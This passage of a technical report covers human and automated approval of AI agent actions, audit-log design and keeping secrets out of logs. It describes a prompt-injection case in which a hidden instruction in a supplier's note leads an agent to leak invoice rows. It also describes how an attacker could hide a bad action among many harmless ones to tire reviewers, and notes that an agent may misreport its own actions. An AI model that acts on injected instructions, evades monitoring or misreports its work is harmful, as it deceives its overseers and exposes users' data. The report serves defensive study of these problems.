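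One group approved or refused every action. In the second group, a model allowed some actions and sent the rest to the participant. The third group first chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private information.

| Design | Participants | Overreach blocked | Prompts per person | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
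| Approval for every action | 34 | 59.6% | 18.0 | 142 s |
| Model review first | 44 | 53.9% | 10.0 | 120 s |
| User's own rules | 35 | 39.6% | 10.9 | 129 s |

The users' rules protected them least, mainly because participants chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, which left the decision for later. Of the 148 overreaching actions that went ahead in this group, participants approved 133 when asked, and the other 15 ran automatically under "allow". No assigned task needed private information, so "never" would have been a perfect rule for it, but participants could not have known that in advance, and only 10 of the 35 chose it.

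In the second group, Yan's model sent all seven overreaching actions to the participant, so people made the final decision on each, as in the first group. The second group therefore does not test a model that makes decisions alone. After a correction for multiple comparisons, the difference between users' rules and approval for every action was still statistically reliable, but the difference between users' rules and model review was not.

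The approvals of overreach may not all have been mistakes. A person who didn't ask for travel insurance may be glad to have it for $12, and is entitled to accept it. Nearly everyone allowed the assistant to call the airport. Stronger evidence of mistaken approvals comes from participants who had said before the simulation that the assistant should never take a particular action. When their rules later sent such actions to them for a decision, they approved 24 of 56.

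Yan's participants blocked overreach far more often than Anthropic's testers blocked dangerous commands. The participants saw only 18 actions, described in plain language, and more than a third were overreach. The testers saw one dangerous command among many ordinary ones. A single figure for how well people catch bad actions would be misleading, because the rate depends on how requests look, how many there are and how often something is wrong.

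### Steps that are harmless one at a time

Some actions look harmless even to a careful reader. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, give an example close to the bookkeeping service's work:

1. A user asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send the outside auditor "summary totals only".
2. The agent reads a supplier's note that contains a hidden instruction.
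3. It follows the instruction and copies the full invoice rows into a file called `report.csv`.
4. It asks for approval to send `report.csv` to the auditor.

The user allows the email tool, the auditor is an approved recipient and the file name is ordinary. The request breaks the user's rule only because of what the agent put in the file at step 3. Hossain and colleagues call this a cumulative violation, which a reviewer can recognise only by relating the request to earlier steps. A reviewer can recognise a local violation, such as a payment to a forbidden recipient, from the request alone.

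They built an approval screen called the Cumulative Consent Ledger. Its monitor records the agent's actual tool calls and tracks which files came from which, as information-flow control does. The screen shows the user's restriction word for word, the exact action, and an explanation that the attachment came from raw invoice rows. The reviewer can open the records behind that explanation. The screen doesn't label the action a violation, so the reviewer still has to decide.

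Eighty volunteers each made 12 decisions, half of them on unsafe requests. Each volunteer used one of four screens:

| What the reviewer saw | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 s |
| Description and exact tool arguments | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 s |
| The same, plus the user's restriction and a full log in time order | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 s |
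| Consent Ledger, with the same facts as the log | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 s |

Most of the improvement came from giving reviewers more facts. The last two rows compare two ways of organising the same facts, and the difference between them is uncertain. After adjustment, the rate of unsafe approvals was 7.9 percentage points lower with the Ledger than with the log, but the plausible range ran from 19.7 points lower to 3.8 points higher. With each screen, reviewers approved 7 of 30 violations that depended on a chain of steps.

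Even with the best screen, people approved nearly a quarter of the unsafe requests. Half of the requests they saw were unsafe, and they might pay less attention at work, where unsafe requests are rare. People took twice as long per decision with the Ledger as with a short description, so reviewing 60 requests would take about 33 minutes instead of 16.

Hossain and colleagues also tested the monitor as an automatic gate, which blocked an action if it found a violation or lacked the evidence to rule one out. With one agent, unsafe actions went through in 6 of 120 attack runs, compared with 52 without the gate, and the agent completed 100 of 120 legitimate tasks instead of 104. This is a large gain in safety for a small loss of completed tasks, but it requires complete records of what the agent did. When some records were missing, completion of legitimate tasks fell to 76.7%. The monitor also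 works only if the user has stated the restriction, and Yang and colleagues found that ordinary requests lack this information.

### How much a reviewer can handle

If attention runs out, sending more actions to a person could make a system less safe. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, modelled this with 125 coding actions that he had labelled by hand. In his simulation, the chance that the reviewer judges request number *ℓ* correctly is

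**reliability = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, *ℓ* − *C*))**

where *C* is the number of requests the reviewer can handle before tiring. With *C* = 25, the reviewer makes no mistakes on the first 25 requests. Reliability drops to 60% by the 45th request and to 20% by the 65th, where it stays. A guard program scores each action's risk, sends the riskier ones to the reviewer and allows the rest.

| Reviewer's capacity | Safest share of actions to send | Dangerous actions that get through at that share | Dangerous actions that get through if the guard sends everything |
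|---|---|---|---|
| 10 requests | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 requests | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 requests | 72% | 22% | 39% |

Sending every request to the reviewer is worse because each routine request uses attention that a later, dangerous one may need. An attacker could exploit this by hiding one bad action among many harmless ones. In the simulation with a capacity of 25, a guard that sent 88% of routine actions to the reviewer let the bad action through 40% of the time after 50 harmless ones, while a guard that sent 26% stopped it every time.

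Turan states that the pattern follows from his assumptions and that he did not measure real people. Anthropic's testers got worse over time, which supports the direction of the effect. But they began by catching only 17%, while Turan's reviewer begins with a perfect score, which can fall much further. Alder therefore can't use his percentages to decide how many requests to send to its finance manager.

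For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115. Of the 107 who answered questions about permission requests, 47.7% said they read them carefully, 33.6% said they skim them and 20.6% said they approve by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee complained that having to click something every ten seconds defeated the purpose of working faster.

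About three quarters of the people Salerno and colleagues studied said they look more closely at requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges, and 61.7% said they would never give an agent access to sensitive data. People may therefore review a few visibly serious requests better than a stream of similar ones. However, Salerno and colleagues did not check these self-reports against recorded decisions.

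*From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers and found that those who carefully reviewed an agent's code were not clearly more careful when approving its actions. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code, 61% still often approved at least one type of action without a close look, compared with 67% of the others, a difference small enough to be chance. Even a careful code review would miss a command that copies a password file to an outside server, because the command may leave no trace in the code.

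Knowing about the risks didn't seem to make developers more careful. Among those who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of the rest. The researchers adjusted for how much people used agents, because heavy users may both hear of more problems and approve more requests, and the gap remained. The survey can't establish the cause, but it suggests that a warning or a training course would be a weak remedy.

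### Predicting what a user would decide

Software could also learn from a person's earlier decisions and answer on their behalf. Wu, Yang and colleagues, in *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, asked 205 people which personal data an assistant should share in various situations, such as booking a flight. Their system combines each person's past choices with those of people who made similar ones. It predicted 85.1% of decisions correctly, and its high-confidence predictions were correct 94.4% of the time. Accuracy was 66.9% for people with no history, and a few examples of their own decisions raised it by about 11 percentage points.

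This could save many prompts, but an accurate prediction is not necessarily a safe decision. Claude Code users approve 97% of prompts, so a program that always predicted "approve" would be right 97% of the time and would never stop anything. The study reduced this problem by asking people to consider described situations instead of recording their clicks during work. But its participants often gave the assistant too much or too little access, and a system that learns from them may repeat those errors. Salerno and colleagues also warn against treating repeated approvals as a stable preference.

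A prediction also doesn't meet the conditions for a valid approval, because nobody has judged the particular action. Alder could use predictions to suggest a standing permission, such as "share invoice dates with the delivery company", and ask the clerk to confirm it once. A wrong guess would then waste a moment of her time instead of exposing a customer's data.

### Choosing between people, models and fixed rules

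Fixed rules work best for any limit that someone can state precisely in advance. A £500 cap on refunds holds as firmly on the thousandth request as on the first. But people often avoid committing to a firm rule when they can't foresee the cases it will cover, as Yan's participants did. An expert at the bookkeeping service could write default rules for all its clients, which each client could then adjust.

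An automated reviewer can examine every action that fixed rules leave open, although, like any model, it lacks the certainty of a fixed rule. It doesn't tire, and on clearly dangerous commands it did far better than people who were busy with something else. It is weakest when nobody has told it the limits of the task, so the host should ask the clerk which customer and which month she means before work starts.

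The best argument for a human approver is that people know things the system doesn't, such as whether Alder really did the same job twice. None of these studies tested an approver who had that kind of knowledge, only a few requests to consider, and their own firm's money at stake. Their poor results for human review therefore don't show whether such a person would be reliable.

Alder could test how often the finance manager catches wrong refunds. Every few weeks, the service could place an invented wrong refund among her real requests, block its payment, and record whether she refuses it. Getting a precise rate from one person would take many months, so the service would do better to pool results from all its clients. If approvers miss most of the planted refunds, the service should send them fewer requests or show them better evidence, and rely more on the refund cap in the meantime.

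## What an audit log must record and how tampering is detected

Alder's finance manager or a fixed rule will sometimes approve a refund that should have been refused. If a customer or an accountant questions the payment months later, somebody must be able to find out what happened. An audit log is a durable record of who did what, under which authority and with what result. Surapani and colleagues hold that people should be able to contest an agent's action afterwards, but Alder can hardly contest a refund if it and the bookkeeping service disagree about what the agent did.

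The software around an agent produces other records too, and developers may assume that one of them will serve.

| Record | Purpose | Why it can't replace an audit log |
|---|---|---|
| Debugging output | Finding faults in the program | Programmers choose its contents, change them freely and soon delete them |
| Performance trace | Finding slow steps | It often covers only a sample of requests |
| Conversation transcript | Showing what the user and the model wrote | It contains the calls the model proposed, which may not be the calls that ran |

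AWS's *AGENTOPS05-BP03 Implement structured logging and comprehensive audit trails* suggests keeping debugging logs for 7–14 days, operational logs for 30–90 days and compliance logs for one to seven years, depending on the law. It also warns against logging only errors. A wrong refund usually goes through without an error, so a log of errors would omit the payment Alder wants to investigate.

### One refund, one record

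An audit log must show an investigator who asked for the refund, which agents handled the request, and which permission and policy version applied. It must also record what ran, what the software refused, who approved the request and what resulted. *An Architecture for Auditing Agent Delegation and Interactions* (Kühlewind and Birkholz, 2026), a draft submitted to the internet standards body IETF, describes the same need as linking intent, delegation, authorization and execution.

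For the Holt Joinery refund, a complete record might look like this:

```
record         20418
written        3 Dec 2026, 14:32:09.412 UTC, by refund-gateway
tenant         Alder
asked by       clerk-12
request        session 7f3a, message 1
agents         bookkeeping-agent, version 3.4
permission     G-551: refund Holt Joinery, max £480, one use
policy         refunds, version 12, rule 3
credential     token T-90 (identifier only)
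action         issue_refund, invoice A-3318, £480.00
digest         9b41...
approved by    finance-manager-2, 14:31:52, digest 9b41...
decision       allowed, see record 20416, 14:32:07.950
result         paid, payment service reference PS-88120
previous hash  c27e...
```

The policy needs a version number because Alder may lower its refund limit in January, and the investigator has to judge December's refund by December's rule. The service must therefore keep its old policies. The matching digests show that the manager approved the same request the host sent. If a main agent had passed the work to a sub-agent, the "agents" line would list both. The "request" line points to the transcript, where the investigator can read the clerk's words without the log storing another copy.

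The gateway wrote an earlier entry, record 20416, before it sent the refund. In *Agent Audit Trail*, Sharif (2026) proposes a log format with two entries for each action in which an agent in a high-risk system moves money or changes anything outside itself, one for the decision and one for the outcome. If the gateway crashes between them, an investigator can see from record 20416 that a £480 refund may have left the account. If the gateway wrote an entry only at the end, the log would have no record of the payment after such a crash.

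The log must also record each refused call and the rule that blocked it. Forty refusals in an hour could mean that a hostile document is steering the agent, or that the policy is too strict. Sharif lists nine standard reasons for refusal, such as a missing permission or a request that repeats an earlier one, so that software can count them.

### Who should write it

The enforcement point should write the record, because it handles the call that actually runs. The agent's own account is text generated by the model, so it may report a failed refund as successful, omit one that the agent made by mistake, or repeat a false explanation from the supplier's PDF.

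Sharif allows an agent without an externally verified identity to write its own records, and says the first record of each session should declare this. For agents with stronger identities, he recommends that a separate component, such as a gateway, write the records and sign them with its own key. In *AGTP-LOG* (Hood, 2026), another draft, the platform that runs the log signs every entry with a key the agent never holds, so the agent can't forge its own records.

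The agent's explanation is still worth keeping as a clue to why it acted, but it needs to be labeled as the agent's claim, even when a trustworthy component stores it. In Sharif's worked example, a separate gateway records a £500 payment, and one entry includes a risk score of 0.12. The draft defines that score as the agent's own assessment, so recording it in a separate gateway doesn't make it accurate.

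A gateway can record only the calls that pass through it. If the agent also runs scripts with network access, a script could issue a refund by calling the payment service directly. The refund would then appear in the payment service's own records but not in the gateway's log.

### Records that never existed

On 4 July 2025 Zack Korman, of the security training company Pistachio, found a gap in the audit log of Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that can read a company's files. He reports in Pistachio's *Copilot Broke Your Audit Log, but Microsoft Won’t Tell You* that the log normally listed a file when Copilot summarised it, but omitted the file if the user asked for a summary that didn't link to it. heise online's news report *AI assistant* describes the result as an empty log entry. An employee about to join a competitor could have read confidential files through Copilot and left no usable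 trace.

Korman found the flaw by accident when log entries he was producing to test a product proved unreliable, so he concluded that ordinary users had probably caused gaps by accident too. Microsoft rated the flaw "important" and told him that a full fix would arrive on 17 August, but that it would not issue a public vulnerability number and had no plans to inform customers. According to Pistachio, Michael Bargury of the security firm Zenity had disclosed the same problem a year earlier. The OECD's *Microsoft Copilot Flaw Enables Undetectable Access to Sensitive Files* (2025) classes the case as an AI incident, although it describes no specific harm.

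Korman's account does not give the cause. The symptom suggests that the log entry depended on whether Copilot's answer linked to the file rather than on whether Copilot read it. If the file store had logged the access when it handed over the file, the wording of the answer could not have affected the entry.

Microsoft had a second logging gap that summer, in Copilot Studio, where companies build their own agents. Datadog Security Labs' *Uncovering agent logging gaps in Copilot Studio* (2026) found that four kinds of administrative change left no entry, although Microsoft's documentation listed them as logged. Someone with permission to edit an agent could have removed its login requirement, switched off its conversation log, published the agent and then extracted its data as an anonymous visitor. Microsoft fixed all four by early October 2025, but in November two were again not being logged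 reliably. In March 2026, Microsoft's engineers said they couldn't reproduce the problem.

Nobody had altered a record in either case, so a check for tampering would have found nothing wrong. The bookkeeping service needs separate checks for missing records:

1. The gateway refuses to send a refund until the log confirms that it has stored the decision. An outage of the log then stops refunds, which is reasonable for payments but may be too strict for searches.
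2. Each record gets the next number in a sequence, so a lost record leaves a gap. This can't reveal an event that never received a number.
3. Every night, software compares the payment service's list of refunds with the log, matching them by reference. A refund that appears only in the payment service's list went through without a record.
4. After every software release, a tester carries out one action of each kind and looks for its entry. Datadog Security Labs did this and allowed 24 hours for late entries to arrive. The two events that disappeared again after a fix are a good reason to keep repeating the test.

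The third check is the strongest for money because it relies on a list that the bookkeeping service doesn't write. Reading a file leaves no such list unless the file store keeps its own log.

### A chain of three records

Suppose now that the records exist and somebody wants to change one. A hash chain makes a change visible by including each record's predecessor in its hash:

***h*ᵢ = *H*(*h*ᵢ₋₁ ‖ recordᵢ)**

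*H* is a hash function, ‖ joins two pieces of data, and *h*₀ is a fixed starting value. The log stores each hash beside its record. In the following example, the clerk approved a refund that only the finance manager was allowed to approve, and someone later edits the second record to hide this. The hashes are invented and cut to four characters; hashes from SHA-256, a common hash function, have 64.

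| Record | Text | Stored hash | Hash after the edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Agent proposes a £600 refund | 5d1a | 5d1a |
| 2 | ~~Clerk~~ Finance manager approves | 8c70 | e294 |
| 3 | Payment service pays £600 | 31bf | 06d8 |

An auditor who recomputes the chain gets e294 for the second record, but the log contains 8c70. If the editor has also replaced 8c70 with e294, the mismatch moves to the third record. That record's text is unchanged, but its hash depends on the second record's hash, so the auditor gets 06d8 instead of the logged 31bf.

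The editor can replace that one too, which makes the whole chain consistent again. Someone who controls the entire log can always do this, because computing the hashes requires no secret. Sharif estimates that putting a record into standard form and hashing it takes about 0.11 milliseconds. If an agent produces 10,000 records a day, someone could rebuild a year's log in under seven minutes. Cutting records off the end is even easier, because the first two records form a valid chain without the third.

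### Signatures, checkpoints and storage that nobody can rewrite

Each further protection gives something to a party that someone altering the log doesn't control. With a digital signature, this is a private key, which the gateway uses to sign every record. Anyone can check the signature with the matching public key, and an intruder who can edit the database but lacks the private key can't sign the altered version. Sharif estimates that signing takes one or two milliseconds per record. Signatures don't protect against whoever holds the private key, which in this case is the bookkeeping service.

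That matters if the dispute is between the service and its client. Sharif argues that an independent recorder has no incentive to omit or alter records. This is true of a gateway that watches an agent, but a company that owns both has such an incentive when its faulty software refunds the wrong customer. In the third draft of *SCITT AI Agent Execution*, Emirdag (2026) points out that an operator can change any log it controls, and proposes that an independent party keep the evidence.

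Checkpoints provide part of that benefit with little overhead. Every hour, the service sends the latest hash to an outside party, such as Alder's accountants. If they received 31bf at three o'clock, comparing it with the log would reveal a rebuilt chain that ends in 06d8 or a log that now stops at the second record. The accountants learn nothing about the refunds from the hash alone. The service could also use a timestamp authority, a company that signs a hash together with the current time. A rebuilt chain would need a new, later timestamp. Each request takes roughly 50–200 milliseconds, so Sharif recommends sending records in batches. Checkpoints can't reveal changes to records added since the last one, so an hourly schedule leaves up to an hour of records unprotected.

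A chain is awkward when Alder wants to verify just one record. Its accountants would need every later record up to the next checkpoint, and some of those might belong to Birch. The service could keep a separate chain for each client, or it could use a Merkle tree, which hashes records in pairs, then hashes the pairs, and continues until one value, the root, is left. For four records *r*₁ to *r*₄:

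**root = *H*( *H*(*H*(*r*₁) ‖ *H*(*r*₂)) ‖ *H*(*H*(*r*₃) ‖ *H*(*r*₄)) )**

To verify *r*₂, the accountants need that record, the hash of *r*₁, the combined hash of the other pair, and the root from a checkpoint. They compute a root from the record and the two hashes, then check that it matches the checkpoint's. The number of extra hashes grows very slowly with the size of the log, and 20 are enough for a million records. A similar short proof can show that today's log still contains all of yesterday's. The service could still cheat by giving Alder one root and Birch another, so recipients have to compare the roots they receive or get them from the same public place.

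Write-once storage prevents the changes that these methods detect. AWS recommends its Object Lock feature in "compliance mode" for records that regulators may want to see. Sharif suggests keeping two copies of the log, one for everyday searches and one that accepts only additions. Someone other than the agent's operator should run the second copy, and software should compare the two every hour or every day. The second copy adds slightly to storage costs. Sharif estimates 3.6–7.2 GB a year for 10,000 records a day. The second copy also makes mistakes permanent, which is a serious problem if a password gets into the log.

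### A perfect chain of false records

None of these methods can prove that a record was true when the gateway wrote it. If a fault makes the gateway log £480 but send £4,800, the signature will still be valid, the checkpoint will match, and write-once storage will preserve the wrong figure for seven years. If a colleague uses the clerk's unlocked computer, the record will correctly identify the clerk's account, but an investigator who assumes the clerk was using it will blame the wrong person. Similarly, an approval entry shows only that somebody pressed the button, and the experiments with human reviewers give plenty of reason to doubt that everyone who presses it has read the request.

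They can't prove completeness either. If the gateway never wrote a record, the chain simply runs from the previous record to the next one.

Sharif's draft claims too much on one such point. Each record has a "phase" field that shows whether the recorder wrote it before, during or after the action, and the draft treats an entry marked as written before the action as proof that a decision came first. But the recorder fills in that field itself, and the draft forbids false values without providing a way to detect them. A timestamp authority's token on the decision record would be better evidence if it were earlier than the payment service's own time for the refund. The remedy for the faulty gateway is also a comparison with the payment service's list, this time of the amounts.

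### The Agent Audit Trail draft

Sharif, of CyberSecAI, published the second version of his format on 19 August 2026. Every record has twelve required fields, including the agent's identity and version, the type of action, the outcome, the phase and the hash of the previous record. Each session forms its own chain. It opens with a record that should list the enabled tools, and should close with one that includes a hash covering the session. If the agent crashes, monitoring software should add a closing record that reports the failure. The second version added the phase field after developers who built software on the March version pointed out that a compliant log could still provide no evidence that a policy check had stopped anything.

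None of the format's twelve required fields identifies the person who made the request, the tenant or the permission. The policy's name is optional, and there is no dedicated field for someone who approves an action without changing it. Developers can add these details, but two systems may add them differently, which defeats the purpose of a common format. The draft also replaces a tool's arguments with a hash, for privacy. An investigator could confirm that a given refund request matches the record, but couldn't learn from the record which customer received the money. Each session also has a separate chain, so deleting a whole session leaves every other chain intact. Storing each session's closing hash in a separate system, as Sharif advises, would expose the deletion if the session had closed.

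Sharif's draft is an individual Internet-Draft, a document that a person submits to the IETF for discussion. "Standards Track" on its first page is the status he is seeking. The IETF's page for the March version lists no publication stream, which means that no IETF group had taken it up. The August version expires on 19 February 2027 unless he replaces it. Hood, Emirdag, and (jointly) Kühlewind and Birkholz have submitted competing individual drafts, so a developer who adopts any of these formats now should expect to change later.

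### Logging duties under the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act requires logs only for high-risk systems. These are AI systems for the sensitive uses listed in Annex III, such as biometric identification, and AI in products covered by the safety laws in Annex I. An agent that refunds invoices probably isn't high-risk, but one that screened job applicants for Alder probably would be.

| Duty | Who has it | Where |
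|---|---|---|
| The system must be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime | Provider, the company that develops the system or sells it under its own name | Article 12 |
| Keep the logs under its control for at least six months | Provider | Article 19 |
| Keep the logs under its control for at least six months | Deployer, the organisation that uses the system | Article 26 |

Article 12 of the EU AI Act, reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya in *Article 12 Record-Keeping*, requires logs to record events that help identify risks or substantial modifications, monitor the system after its sale and follow its operation. It does not require a hash chain or any other protection against tampering. Under Article 19, reproduced in the firm's *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs*, the provider must keep logs for as long as suits the system's purpose, and for at least six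 months, unless other law, particularly data protection law, sets a different period. *Record keeping*, a guide to the Act, describes a similar minimum for deployers.

None of these duties applies yet. The European Union amended the Act in a law signed on 8 July 2026, and the duties now start on 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and on 2 August 2028 for the products in Annex I. A system on the market before its start date is covered only if its design later changes significantly, but one intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. Sharif's draft, published six weeks after the signing, still gives August 2026 as the start, and it also attributes the six-month minimum to Article 12.

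Delayed technical standards were one reason for the postponement. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, reports that the standards bodies had missed two deadlines and published one harmonised standard, on quality management. Companies that follow a harmonised standard are legally presumed to comply with the requirements it covers. No harmonised standard for logging exists yet, and following an individual Internet-Draft doesn't create that presumption.

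## Keeping secrets out of audit logs

An audit log is a bad place for a password because the log has to last for months or years, resist changes and be readable by investigators. Anyone who reads the log could use the password, and the hash chain that exposes tampering also makes the password hard to remove.

A log is secret-safe if someone who reads all of it gains no new ability to act as anyone else. This is a narrower goal than privacy, since the bookkeeping service's log could be secret-safe and still reveal that Holt Joinery pays its bills late.

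| Kind of data | Example | What an investigator needs | What Alder can do after a leak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secret | The key for the payment service | Which key the host used, never its value | Replace it |
| Personal data | A customer's phone number | Sometimes the value itself | Delete copies, but the number stays known |
| Confidential data | Alder's price list | Sometimes the value itself | Delete copies, but a rival may have read it |

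Tools that detect one kind of sensitive data often miss others. Grafana's *PII and secrets redaction*, the documentation for a monitoring product, describes a filter that detects keys, tokens and email addresses but not names, street addresses or phone numbers. To catch those, Grafana offers a second check by a language model, which adds a model call to every request.

### How a secret gets into a log

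If the host logs everything that passes through it, a secret can arrive by six routes:

1. **User message.** The clerk pastes Alder's bank password so that the agent can "check the account".
2. **Tool argument.** The model copies the password into a command.
3. **Tool output.** Xia and Park (2026), in *SlotGuard*, describe a debugging command that listed running programs. One program's command line included an API key as a fallback value, so the key entered the transcript.
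4. **Error text.** A service rejects a call and returns the whole request, including the key.
5. **Web address.** Some services accept a key as part of the address, and many programs record addresses routinely.
6. **The agent's own repetition.** The model quotes the password in a reply, and the host logs it again.

A credential broker keeps the host's own keys away from the model, but it can't stop a clerk from pasting a password.

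*Soei* (Khan and Kumar K S, 2026) counted how often strings that looked like credentials appeared in records of one developer's real work with a coding agent between April and October 2026. Of 102,233 raw records from 45 sessions, 1,326 contained such strings, and these came from 16 sessions. The agent produced about 97% of the affected records (654 messages and 628 tool arguments), and the other 44 were the developer's prompts.

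The test for what "looked like credentials" was loose, because the patterns included any assignment to a password field. Only 208 matches were high-confidence tokens. These were copies of five distinct tokens, each appearing about 40 times on average, so the developer had few secrets to replace but many copies to find.

Code that people add to an agent can also leak secrets. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *How Your Credentials Are Leaked by LLM Agent Skills*, studied skills, which are packages of instructions and code that extend an agent. They sampled 17,022 of the 170,226 skills in one marketplace and searched them for suspicious handling of credentials. They then ran 3,156 candidates in isolated containers with fake credentials that carried a marker unique to each skill. Three reviewers examined the 1,427 skills that behaved suspiciously and confirmed leaks in 520, or 3.1% of the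 sample. Of these, 83 were malicious and 437 leaked credentials through carelessness.

Of the 1,371 faults in the careless skills, 1,007 (73.5%) exposed information through output, mostly print statements that developers had added for debugging and never removed. Those 1,007 were 59% of all 1,708 faults, including the malicious ones. One skill for Google's office software printed both of the user's access tokens. An agent's host captures printed output and gives it to the model, so a secret that might do little harm on a developer's own screen can reach the transcript and every log made from it.

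### What a count of zero can show

Khan and Kumar K S also converted the 45 sessions into a filtered ledger of 42,398 events. It took up a fifth of the space, and searching it with the same credential patterns found no matches.

That zero shows only that no string in the ledger matched those patterns, which covered private keys, password assignments and three companies' tokens. A bank password in an ordinary sentence would match none of them. The ledger's design is better evidence, because it leaves out prompts, messages, commands and tool output, so there are few places where a secret could appear. The zero also applies only to the ledger. The raw transcripts still contained the tokens, and Khan and Kumar K S wrote that the developer must replace them before any wider use of the data.

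How much a zero proves depends on the scanner's recall, the share of real secrets that it finds. *Secrets That Survive Everything* (2026) tested nine scanners on 194 credentials exposed by real web applications. The best, which was the paper's own, found 77.8%, while another found 20.6%. If a log contains *n* secrets and a scanner finds each one independently with probability *r*, then

**chance of a false zero = (1 − *r*)ⁿ**

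If misses were independent, the chance of missing all five secrets would be about 0.05% for the best scanner and 32% for the weaker one. But real scanners miss whole types of credential at a time, so even a scanner with good average recall could miss all five if they were of one unfamiliar type.

### Recording only listed fields

The strongest filter records only the fields needed to answer the questions investigators will ask, such as the invoice, amount and approver for a refund. It leaves out everything else, so it doesn't have to detect a secret to exclude it.

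Agent Assembly's *Audit and assurance*, the documentation for an open-source control system for agents, describes a filter that combines this with a list of banned fields. The filter removes banned fields, such as prompts and tool results, at any depth in a record. It also drops unknown top-level fields and counts them, so engineers notice when a program starts sending something new. A new field inside a permitted one could still get through if its name isn't on the banned list.

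Free text causes most of the remaining trouble. If the service lists "reason for refund" as a field, a clerk can type a password into it. Fixed choices such as "duplicate invoice" or "faulty goods" prevent this but lose any detail that doesn't fit.

### Pattern and entropy detection

Text that the log has to keep needs a scanner. Pattern rules look for a known format, such as a fixed prefix followed by 43 permitted characters. Entropy rules look for strings that seem random:

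**entropy = −Σ *p*ᵢ log₂ *p*ᵢ**

where *p*ᵢ is the share of the string made up of character *i*. A long random key has high entropy, while `aaaaaaaa` has none.

Punctuation in or next to a key can stop a pattern from detecting it. In *Boundary-Mutation Testing for Pattern-Based Secret Detection*, Mishra (2026) generated credentials from scanners' own rules and placed them in different surrounding text. Gitleaks, a widely used scanner, missed six of the nine credential types it normally detects when a comma, a closing bracket or an "&" followed the credential. Web addresses use "&" to separate their parts, so a key in the middle of an address is easy to miss. In Mishra's own scanner, five of the 24 rules tested often failed when the key ended in a hyphen, which would affect one in 64 keys for one email service.

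Mishra did not test encoded secrets, which a scanner that searches for the original characters will miss. Neither kind of rule will reliably find `oak-table-71`, a valid password that looks like a product code.

False alarms also matter. Mishra's scanner raised ten alerts on 292,527 lines of real code, all of them false. Audit logs are even harder for entropy rules because they contain many random-looking values that must be preserved. Replacing the digests and chain hashes would destroy the evidence, so the host should scan free text and leave those fields unchanged.

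### Names, random tokens and keyed fingerprints

An audit record can name the credential the host used, such as "token T-90", so that an investigator can identify it while the token itself stays in the broker. In *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary* (2026), an agent's code completed a call by naming a connection and never held the key. The name of a long-lived key should include a version so that investigators can tell whether a record refers to the old value or its replacement.

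This works only for secrets the host manages, and the name must not itself grant access. Some web applications accept a session identifier as proof of login. If "conversation 7f3a" in the log were also the value in the clerk's browser cookie, anyone who read the log could take over her session.

The service can replace a customer's card number with a random token, such as C-2207, and keep the pair in a separate, protected table. Nobody can calculate the card number from the token alone, but an intruder who gets the table can reverse every token. If the service uses the same token for a card each time, both investigators and snoopers can see that two refunds went to one card.

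A keyed fingerprint needs no table:

**fingerprint = HMAC(*K*, value)**

HMAC, the function that macaroons use to combine a key with a message, can turn a value into a fingerprint using a key *K*. The same value and key always give the same fingerprint, and nobody without *K* can compute it. HashiCorp's *Audit devices* describes how Vault, a program that stores secrets for other software, replaces most text in its audit log with these fingerprints. If a password leaks, an authorised investigator can have Vault compute its fingerprint, then search the log for matches.

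Vault fingerprints text but not numbers, so a PIN sent as a number appears in full in the log. It can also log request headers without fingerprinting them, and one setting turns fingerprinting off entirely. If an administrator disables a log and later re-enables it, Vault computes fingerprints with a new random value, so nobody can match them against the old entries. Anyone allowed to request fingerprints can also test guesses at a secret against the log, so the service should restrict that permission and record its use.

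### Why a plain hash can fail

If a developer stores an ordinary hash of a secret instead of a keyed one, an attacker can hash every plausible value until one matches, even though nobody can reverse the hash function.

Suppose the log shows a 16-digit card number as `400000******1234`, beside a hash of the full number. Six digits are missing, which gives 10⁶ or a million possibilities. The last digit of a card number is a check digit, calculated from the others, and only one combination in ten is consistent with it:

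**10⁶ ÷ 10 = 100,000 candidates**

| Value behind the hash | Possible values | Time to try all of them at a billion a second |
|---|---|---|
| Card number with the first six and last four digits shown | 100,000 | 0.0001 seconds |
| Refund on one of 10,000 invoices, for any amount up to £500 | 500 million | Half a second |
| Random 128-bit API key | 3.4 × 10³⁸ | About 10²² years |

The card industry's security standard, reproduced in WithPCI's *3.5.1 PAN is rendered unreadable anywhere it is stored*, calls it "relatively trivial" to reconstruct a card number from its hashed and truncated versions. PCI SSC's *How can an entity ensure that hashed and truncated versions cannot be* (2025), from the council behind the standard, says the simplest solution is not to store both. The council's current rules also require a keyed hash when a company uses hashing to make card numbers unreadable.

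A plain hash protects the random API key because there are too many possible keys to try. A keyed fingerprint gives the card number similar protection, since the attacker would have to guess a random *K* as well as the six digits. The second row of the table shows a weakness in Sharif's log format, which hashes tool arguments. Somebody who knows how Alder numbers its invoices could recover most refunds from the hashes almost at once.

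### Encrypted fields and access by tenant

Sometimes an investigator needs the original text, for instance to check whether the clerk asked for one refund or two. The log can store this text encrypted, with the key kept elsewhere.

Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026), in *Agent Flight Recorder*, keep the encrypted text apart from the chained records and derive a key for each record in two steps:

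**batch key = HKDF(master secret, batch number)**

**record key = HKDF(batch key, record identifier)**

HKDF derives one key from another, and nobody can recover the original key from the derived one. An accountant investigating three refunds out of a thousand gets three record keys and can read only those three records. But anyone who gets the batch key can derive the key for every record in the batch. If the bookkeeping service put Alder's and Birch's records in one batch, a court order for Alder's batch key would expose Birch's records too. Each tenant should therefore have its own master secret.

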